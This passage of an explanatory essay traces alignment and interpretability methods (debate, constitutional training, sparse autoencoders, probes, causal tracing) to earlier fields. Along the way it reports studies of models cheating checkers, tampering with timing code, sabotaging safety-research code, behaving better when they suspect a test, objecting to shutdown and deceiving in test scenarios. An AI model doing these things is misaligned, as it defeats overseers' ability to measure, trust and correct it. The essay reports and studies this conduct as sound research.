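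The evidence for debate is mixed so far. In a 2022 study, people who read short arguments for both answers to hard reading questions did no better than people who read no arguments. Longer debates worked better. In 2023, judges who couldn't read the source text were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after talking to one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In a 2024 study with debating models, human judges reached 88%, against 60% without any help. But these judges lacked a text, which is easier to make up for than a lack of expertise. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so complicated that the honest one can't find the flaw. In 2025, Irving and two colleagues proposed a new form of debate to address this problem, again using complexity theory. Debate is still mostly a proposal as a way of training widely used models.

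### Training on written principles

Developers changed their practice more when they began giving models written principles. Anthropic introduced this method in December 2022 as constitutional AI. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer according to a principle, and rewrote it. The developers trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developers used those comparisons to train a reward model. The method still relied on comparative judgments like Thurstone's, but a language model, rather than a person, now made the judgments about harmlessness.

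The early principles came from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic expects models that understand these reasons to cope better with new situations, and keeps strict rules only for a few dangerous cases, such as help with biological weapons. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. *Claude's Constitution* lists two lead authors, both philosophers, and its contributors include several Claude models.

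OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also dropped much of the detailed style guidance.

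Legal scholars have argued about this choice for generations. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against vehicles in a park covers bicycles and roller skates. Lon Fuller replied by asking whether it would stop veterans from putting a working army truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. Their point, that nobody can apply a rule without deciding what it is for, is close to Anthropic's reason for adding explanations. Law and philosophy supplied the content and form of these documents, but AI researchers had to invent the procedure that turns a document into changes in a network's weights. That procedure depends on models that can already read and apply a principle. By the grades used here, law was only a loose inspiration for the method.

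The best public test of such training is an experiment that OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research published in September 2025. They trained two models to recall and reason about a short set of written principles against secretly breaking rules or hiding information. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the trained models more often mentioned that they might be in a test, and models behaved better when they thought this.

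Anthropic warns that Claude won't always live up to the constitution, and according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec. The documents themselves can be weak too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

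### Goodhart, Campbell and reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the player sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies.

Social scientists had described the general problem in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued at about the same time that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it. Campbell's examples included school tests, which stop measuring what pupils know once teachers teach to raise scores.

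"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that made reward hacking a standard topic in AI safety research, cites Goodhart's law. But AI researchers had already found the problem independently. In 1998, a program rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles, because it wasn't penalized for riding away. Goodhart and Campbell gave the field a name for the problem and a general diagnosis, but researchers would have noticed it without them.

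The mechanism also differs, because teachers and bankers change their behaviour in response to a target they know about. A training procedure can make a measure unreliable without any such reaction, since searching for high scores also finds answers that the measure overrates.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI expressed the diagnosis as a formula. They treated one large reward model's scores as the true ones, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then picked the answers that the smaller ones scored highest. The true score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far this selection moves the answering model from its original behaviour. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and is back to 1.6 at d = 8, while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. Developers therefore often penalise a model for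 moving too far from its original behaviour, and collect new comparisons as it changes.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not rely on a fallible rater, but models can still cheat the checker. In June 2025 METR reported that o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at research engineering tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its work. That November, Anthropic researchers described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although it still cheated on the tasks. This remedy depends on how language models generalise from one kind of behaviour to another, and does not follow from Goodhart's law or Campbell's law.

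## Where interpretability methods came from

RLHF and the other training methods reward a model for its outputs, but a model can give a good answer for a bad reason. Interpretability researchers look for the reason by studying the model's internal activity to work out what it computes. They have better access to their subject than any neuroscientist does. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, they can record every unit at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. They have borrowed much of neuroscience's vocabulary, calling units "neurons" and groups of connected units "circuits", but many of their methods come from statistics.

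### Units that respond to unrelated things

The simplest approach is to look at what makes each unit active. It often fails because many units respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. A layer of 512 units can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent many more features (meaningful properties of the text) if their directions overlap slightly and only a few features are present at a time, but then each unit helps represent many features.

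A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this. It takes the layer's activity x, a list of numbers, and computes a larger set of feature values fᵢ, none of them negative. It then rebuilds the activity as x̂ = Σfᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction it has learned for feature i. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The coefficients add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the second, which has one active feature instead of two. After training, researchers label each direction by reading the text that activates it.

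*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the penalty also shrinks the values of features that are rightly active. With λ = 1, the best value for the third feature in the example is 4.5 instead of 5. Newer designs such as TopK keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero.

### Vision science and signal processing

Two vision researchers, Olshausen and Field, published almost the same objective in 1996 in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They wanted to explain why the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found respond to bars at particular angles. They described small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns. Their training minimised the squared error plus a penalty on the weights, and one penalty they tried was the sum of absolute values, as in a sparse autoencoder. After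 training on about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become short edges at particular places and angles, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

Statisticians and engineers were using the same penalty by the mid-1990s. Robert Tibshirani's lasso used it to pick a few useful variables for a regression, and David Donoho and colleagues used it to describe a signal with a few waveforms from a large fixed set. About ten years later, Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others developed the theory of compressed sensing. They proved that if only k of n possible components are active, roughly k ln(n/k) measurements are enough to recover them. For 20 active features out of 4,096, that is about 106 measurements, multiplied by a constant, so a layer of 512 units could plausibly hold all 4,096 features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues proved similar results for a simplified network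 layer in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

But compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks. Researchers have to learn them from the data, as Olshausen and Field did. Engineers call this dictionary learning, and their best-known method, K-SVD, builds on the vision researchers' work. The two lines of research had therefore partly merged before anyone applied them to language models.

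The researchers who used sparse autoencoders to interpret language models drew on both vision research and signal processing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues call their task equivalent to sparse dictionary learning and cite Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), which appeared in a vision research journal. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) prompted both this work and a 2023 project by Bricken and colleagues, who thank Olshausen for comments. It calls the search for feature directions a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem and uses compressed sensing to estimate how many features could fit in a model.

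The autoencoder came from machine learning, where researchers had been training sparse autoencoders on images since at least 2011. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods first. They chose the autoencoder because it could handle billions of examples, and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model could not access.

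The objective is a borrowed mechanism, and vision science deserves the most credit for it. Olshausen and Field took the idea of an efficient code from Horace Barlow, a physiologist who applied Shannon's information theory to the senses, so Gershman could fairly trace part of the objective to mathematics. Interpretability researchers would probably have reached something similar without the visual cortex, since the lasso already used the penalty and learning the directions as well is a natural next step.

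### Four thousand features from 512 units

Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on a 512-unit layer of a very small transformer, using eight billion samples of the layer's activity. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the text overall, but 81% of the text where the feature was active and 98% where it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No single unit in the layer was as specific to Arabic, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

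One member of the team scored a sample of features and units for how easy they were to interpret, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for units. When the team replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer had provided. This figure probably overstates how good the reconstruction is, because the zero point is a model with the whole layer switched off. Bricken and colleagues mention that a much smaller layer trained from scratch can reach similar percentages.

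They also ran a control, training an autoencoder on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. They scored the features from both models automatically, by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict when it would be active. The shuffled model got a higher median score than the real one. Many of its features responded to a single word, which made them easy to describe but no help in understanding how the model works. The real model did better on the human scores and on the features' effects on the output.

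### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features helped detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks not seen in training. A linear classifier on the model's activity was nearly perfect. A classifier that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on the new ones. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research, though it still found them helpful for spotting flaws in datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

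Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether these models find the right features. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

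Korznikov and colleagues then compared autoencoders trained on real language models with versions whose directions or activity patterns they had tied to random values:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

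The tests can't show that an autoencoder has found a model's real features. But one of the random versions let each direction move up to 37° from its starting point. A direction that moves that far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting point, so this version may also have learned something real.

Retraining a sparse autoencoder also gives somewhat different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a large improvement in stability, but describes the result as "still far from perfect". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature that works well in a classifier isn't necessarily one the model uses.

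By late 2026 some researchers doubted that the original problem was as bad as it had looked. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the classic evidence for superposition in an early vision network. With ordinary improvements to the design, nearly all the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models.

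In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each unit and what it adds to the output. One unit responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". They found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In Part 2, however, single units were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

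A newer method uses an autoencoder without the sparsity penalty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method turned up cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models, towards work that could help safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

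### Probes and brain decoding

The linear classifier that beat the autoencoders at Google DeepMind is called a probe. Researchers collect a model's activity h on labelled examples and fit weights w and an offset b so that 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) gives the probability that an example is, say, a harmful request. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio popularised probes in 2016 as a way to measure what information can easily be read from each layer of a network.

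Before researchers used probes to read information from neural networks, neuroscientists had been doing much the same with brain scans. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues could tell from the pattern of activity in a person's visual cortex whether they were looking at a face, a house or a chair. But the formula for a probe is logistic regression, which comes from statistics, and neuroscientists soon imported more powerful classifiers from machine learning. Probes and brain decoding came to resemble each other later, and are best seen as two uses of the same statistical tools.

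The neuroscientists' experience would still have been useful, because they had learned that a decoder can find information the brain doesn't use. AI researchers had to learn this again. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict it. On one language model, a linear probe got 97% of parts of speech right and 71% of the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer also got 97% of parts of speech right, but 93% of the random labels, so its score was mostly evidence that it could memorise words. Two years later Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activity and found that how easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model relied on it.

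### Ablation and causal tracing

Researchers switch off parts of a model to find out what it relies on, a method called ablation. Physiologists used the method first. In the 1820s, Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed what the animals could no longer do. The AI pioneer Allen Newell brought the word into computing in the 1970s, in a discussion of speech recognition systems. Although the name came from physiology, engineers hardly needed physiology to know that they could learn about a machine by removing a part.

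In at least one case, the borrowing was closer. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind deleted units from image classifiers, an approach they credited to experimental neuroscience. They found that units that clearly preferred one kind of image, such as cats, mattered no more on average than units with confusing responses. Neuroscientists had spent decades looking for cells with clear preferences, so the result was awkward for both fields.

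Ablation can mislead researchers about what a part does. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, later layers often made up for part of the loss, which can make an important layer look dispensable. Neurologists know the same problem from patients who recover after a stroke. Ablation can also make a part look more specialized than it is. In Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study, removing certain transistors stopped only the game Donkey Kong from running, even though those transistors did simple jobs that weren't specific to that game.

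In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a language model stores facts. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activity. They then ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activity at one layer and one word. Across about a thousand facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the most effective single layer at the last word of the subject raised it by 8.7 points.

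The idea of an indirect effect comes from mediation analysis. It is the part of an effect that passes through one intermediate step, such as the part of a drug's benefit that comes from lower blood pressure. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined such effects in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a general treatment in 2001. Statisticians need strong assumptions to estimate these effects in patients, because nobody can combine the drug with the blood pressure a patient would have had without it. Researchers can run the equivalent combination in a neural network by changing the input while holding an internal activation at its original value.

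Jesse Vig and colleagues brought the method from statistics to language models in 2020 to study gender bias, and they credited their source. It works better on language models than it did in statistics. Cunningham and colleagues used it to test autoencoder features. They took a sentence in which Alice gives Bob a snack and replaced some of its features with those from a version that named Vanessa. They had to change fewer autoencoder features to shift the model's answer than they did when using features from a standard statistical decomposition.

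In 2023, though, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that the layers causal tracing identified as important for a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit when changing that fact.

### Influence functions

Researchers also want to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too much computation, so they use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing an example. The statistician Frank Hampel developed these around 1970 to find out how badly one wrong measurement can distort a result. For example, adding an eleventh measurement that lies 110 above the average of the first ten raises the average by 10, but it moves the median no further than the next measurement above it.

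For a neural network, the effect of giving training example z slightly more weight on the loss for a test example is proportional to

−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where each ∇L lists the slopes of the loss for all the weights, and H is a table of how each slope changes as each weight changes. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the method to modern networks in 2017. The table would have billions of rows for a language model, so in 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to study models with up to 52 billion weights. When the largest model objected to being shut down, the influential passages included science fiction about an AI that wanted to survive. For smaller models, they were more often passages that merely shared some words with the prompt.

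Influence functions are another borrowed mechanism, taken from statistics rather than the study of brains. Hampel's theory assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which large networks do not reach. Juhan Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that the estimates often differ from the results of actually retraining without an example, although they do approximate a related quantity.

### Testing models like people and animals

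Model evaluation draws more on psychology. Psychometricians, who design tests for people, model the chance that a person answers a question correctly as 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. When a = 1, this is Bradley and Terry's formula with a question replacing one competitor.

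In 2024 Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues used such a model to estimate scores on a test of 14,000 questions from 100 of them, with an average error of about two percentage points. METR uses a similar curve to estimate an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. In that curve, a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR acknowledges that the method comes from psychometrics, so this mechanism is also borrowed.

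AI researchers were slower to adopt the psychometricians' concern with validity, which is whether a test measures what its name suggests. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025 and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Tests designed for people can also fail on models. When Tom Sühr and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires in 2023, the models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

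An even older warning came from the study of animals. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, could answer only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer. It was reacting to small movements of the questioner's head. For years, AI researchers neglected to control for such unintended cues. In a popular test from 2015, models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and it was right 67% of the time, about twice as often as guessing. The people who wrote the test had tended to use words like "nobody" in sentences that contradicted the first, so some of the progress in reasoning reported over those three years came from models relying on such words.

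Unfair comparisons can also make models look worse. Researchers had reported that language models did worse than people on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received some training first. When Andrew Lampinen gave a large model a few examples in 2022, it did better than the people had. Psychologists who compare apes with children have long had to ask whether both groups understood the task equally well.

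Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, was repeating the mistakes of the ape-language projects of the 1970s. Those projects had relied on striking anecdotes until Herbert Terrace studied films of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of its signs copied its teachers'. The comparison fits some early demonstrations of scheming. But AI researchers can rerun a model thousands of times, so they have less excuse for relying on anecdotes, and many no longer rely on them.

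### Whether only the vocabulary crossed over

Most of the interpretability methods above resemble neuroscience in little besides vocabulary. Probes, causal tracing and influence functions come from statistics, and ablation took little more than its name from neuroscience.

Even sparse coding changed its meaning when it moved from neuroscience to interpretability. In Olshausen and Field's model, the input is an image and the sparse values represent the firing of brain cells. In an autoencoder, the input is the activity of the AI model's units, and the sparse values exist only in the researcher's tool. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions that brains may favour sparse codes because firing uses energy. An ordinary language model saves no energy when its units are inactive, so that reason for expecting sparseness doesn't apply.

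The objective did carry over, though, and the results depend on it in both cases. Like Fukushima's layers, it could be useful without being an accurate model of the cortex.

A better reply to the sceptic is that both fields study a system of many units that nobody designed in detail, by recording from it and interfering with it, and are prone to the same mistakes. Knowing about a mistake doesn't always prevent it. Automatic scores for interpretability were still standard in 2026, three years after Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model scored higher on them than the real one.

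## Proposals to take alignment ideas from brain and behaviour science

Interpretability researchers borrow from neuroscience to examine models that are already trained. Other researchers want alignment to use brain and behaviour science earlier, when developers decide what to reward. Some of them want to copy how brains acquire motives, while others want to study the people whose judgments supply the rewards.

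### Learning and steering in one brain

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has worked out the first idea in the most detail. *Two subsystems*, part of his online series on "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first, like that of a neural network with random weights, and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reflexes and drives built in by evolution, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. On this view, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status because their steering subsystems reward different things.

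Built-in rules can't refer directly to anything the animal learns. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. Genes can't attach this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns from scratch, so any cell might come to represent the shape. The brainstem therefore has a simple visual system of its own. But people also react strongly to debts and jokes, which no innate detector could recognise.

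Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Adam Marblestone, of the research organisation Convergent Research, explains them in an essay in Asterisk, with laughter as an example:

1. A circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when it detects mild signs of danger, such as tickling, and no sign of serious trouble. Researchers have found such circuits in rats.
2. Meanwhile, a baby's cortex learns patterns from experience, such as a parent pretending to be a monster.
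3. A Thought Assessor receives many of these patterns and learns to predict when the laughter circuit will fire. Connections that help the prediction survive, and the rest weaken.
4. The steering subsystem can use the prediction. Years later, a joke about work contains nothing that an innate detector could pick up, but the assessor predicts laughter from learned ideas about threat and safety.

The rule that trained the Adaline in 1960 is enough for a toy version of the third step. Suppose the assessor receives two patterns, "pretending" and "daylight", with weights that start at 0. After each event, the weight of every pattern that was present changes by half the error:

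| Patterns present | Laughter signal | Prediction | Error | Weight of "pretending" | Weight of "daylight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Daylight only | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Daylight only | 0 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

With more events, the weights approach 1 and 0. The assessor has then connected an innate reaction to a learned idea, although nothing in the genes refers to pretending. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall and others that predict reactions such as crying or goosebumps.

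The important question for alignment is which drives a brain-like AI would have. Byrnes expects developers to include curiosity, because a system probably can't become intelligent without it. They could also add drives that no animal has, such as increasing a company's bank balance. But they could leave out compassion, guilt and loyalty, since some sociopaths understand the world well without them. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI to lack these social drives unless researchers work out how they operate in people and persuade developers to include them. Another option is a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to build one.

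The theory's main concepts come from AI. *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* describes the brain as running a not-yet-invented variation on model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a learned model of the world. This fits Gershman's argument that neuroscientists find in the brain what they already have concepts for. But Byrnes hopes to bring back to AI a list of human social drives and the rules that trigger them, which engineers don't already have.

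### Marblestone's "sweet lesson"

Marblestone argues more broadly that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals, the area where they can still learn most from neuroscience. Marblestone calls this the "sweet lesson", in reply to Sutton's "bitter lesson".

The claim doesn't depend on neuroscience having had much influence on AI. Marblestone describes DeepMind's Atari player as partly an echo of replay in the hippocampus, although the replay method came from Lin's work on robots. If engineers supplied most of the designs and learning rules, that is a reason to look for neuroscience's contribution elsewhere. The training signals for language models are simple compared with an animal's. Pretraining uses one loss, and GRPO gives every word in an answer the same score. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which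 send signals to different compartments of the region where it learns associations.

Songbirds provide the best evidence that brains compute elaborate rewards. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a possible mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on a memory and on the social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires.

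Other evidence is less specific. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone takes this as a sign that much of evolution's innovation was in steering. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hunger, which might require many kinds of cell even if none of them trained the cortex.

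None of this tests Thought Assessors directly. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes presents the account as personal belief and adds that "there is never a neuroscience consensus".

### Whether future AI will resemble a brain

Byrnes's case for alignment depends on his forecast that language models won't become generally intelligent and that developers will end up with a design like the brain's, which learns continuously and has a separate source of rewards. According to *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, developers may well finish building one within a decade or two. Marblestone grants that we can learn little about AI safety from the theory if large enough language models turn out to be sufficient.

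Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argued against this kind of forecast in an online exchange in 2022. Zador and colleagues had just released their NeuroAI paper as a preprint, and a blogger had suggested that safety researchers should take brain-like AI more seriously because the paper had 27 eminent signatories. Christiano replied that simple systems were scaling better than almost all sceptics had expected, and that the relative importance of existing insights from neuroscience had been "consistently decaying".

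One reply was that, given enough funding, the resolution of brain scans could increase a hundredfold in ten years. Christiano agreed that better measurements might produce more useful insights, but still thought the current trend was an important indicator.

The blogger answered that LeCun, Bengio and other signatories could direct research at leading laboratories. Christiano thought that 27 people holding an opinion didn't show it was gaining ground, and that the paper was an attempt to revive an approach that had lost favour. Christiano also cited the 2022 survey of language researchers, in which about 17% thought that scaling could solve practically any important problem. Christiano guessed that the figure had been below 5% before 2018. But 60% of respondents still expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the field's top five results in 2030. The blogger warned against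 extrapolating from such numbers, because opinions in a volatile field can level off or reverse.

Events since then support Christiano's view on capabilities. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues for more cognitive science in the field, yet it acknowledges that AI increasingly exceeds human performance in competition mathematics and coding. Most of the systems that do so are language models, with no component modelled on the hypothalamus.

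Language models also make Byrnes's central puzzle easier. A hypothalamus has no access to the concept of honesty, but a developer can include honesty in a list of principles and have a second model apply it. A reward model resembles a Thought Assessor because it learns to predict a signal from another source, in this case human raters, although reward models were not derived from Byrnes's theory. Developers still can't be sure that rewarding honest-looking answers produces an honest model, so Marblestone's wider point about training signals applies to language models too, even if Byrnes's anatomy turns out not to matter for them.

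### Seven routes from neuroscience to safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), whose 14 authors include Marblestone, evaluates a wider range of approaches, covering seven lines of research. Its goals are robustness (behaving safely when inputs are unexpected), specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance (checking that the system works as intended). A few of the approaches aim instead to simulate a mind along with whatever makes it safe.

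| Route | Main aim |
|---|---|
| Copy how the senses represent the world | Robustness |
| Simulate brains and bodies together, using recordings and behaviour | Simulation |
| Simulate brains in biophysical detail | Simulation |
| Scale up psychologists' probabilistic models of thought | Simulation and assurance |
| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Specification and robustness |
| Work out the brain's loss and reward functions | Specification |
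| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Assurance |

Mineault and colleagues prefer routes that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. They describe many of the proposals as embryonic and think detailed brain simulation is probably many years away. The interpretability route has produced the most results so far, although most of its methods came from statistics.

They also ask whether people are a safe model to copy. Humans wage war and favour their own groups, so Mineault and colleagues want to copy only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. That is sensible, but it has the same problem Gershman raised about biological detail. To choose the right properties, researchers must already know which ones make a person safe and whether those can be separated from the rest.

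### Making a model treat others as itself

Researchers at the company AE Studio tested one idea of this selective kind in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024). They drew on brain scans from studies of empathy. The anterior insula, a brain region, responds more similarly to one's own distress and to another person's in people who have performed extreme acts of altruism than in other people. People with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap and are more likely to deceive. The researchers therefore tried to reduce deception in a language model by making its internal activity more similar when it processes text about itself and text about someone else.

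They wrote pairs of prompts about stealing an object. In one version, the model has this goal and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob has the goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The program runs the model on both prompts, records the activity of one attention layer, and minimises

L = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ(self) − aᵢ(other))²,

where aᵢ is the i-th of the layer's n output numbers. If the two sets of numbers were (1, 3) and (2, 1), the loss would be (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The training data never include an honest answer to imitate.

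In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where to look. Pointing to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 examples:

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
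|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The training reduced scores on a general test of conversation only slightly, from 8.96 to 8.5 out of 10 for the largest model. The two larger models almost stopped deceiving in new stories about a treasure hunt and an escape room. The smallest model still deceived in nearly every treasure hunt and in 59% of escape rooms.

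These effects are large, but they may not mean the models became more honest in general. The training prompts, like the test, were about theft and which room to suggest. A model could pass the main test by answering questions about Bob as it would answer them about itself, which in this game gives the honest answer. The comparison was also weak, because asking for honesty had almost no effect and Carauleanu and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary training on honest answers.

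The evidence that overlap caused the improvement is mixed too. Carauleanu and colleagues first measured one type of layer in Gemma, where the difference between self and other was 0.527 both before and after training. They then measured the attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.7. Choosing a measure after seeing the first result makes a positive finding less convincing. They acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and propose testing models that conceal their aims over longer periods.

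Neuroscience suggested which quantity to change, which is more specific guidance than most loose inspiration provides. Everything else came from machine learning, where researchers were already altering models' internal representations to make the models safer. Overlap training is therefore some evidence that brain research can suggest worthwhile alignment experiments, but much weaker evidence that a mechanism of human empathy works in a language model.

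### Studying the judges

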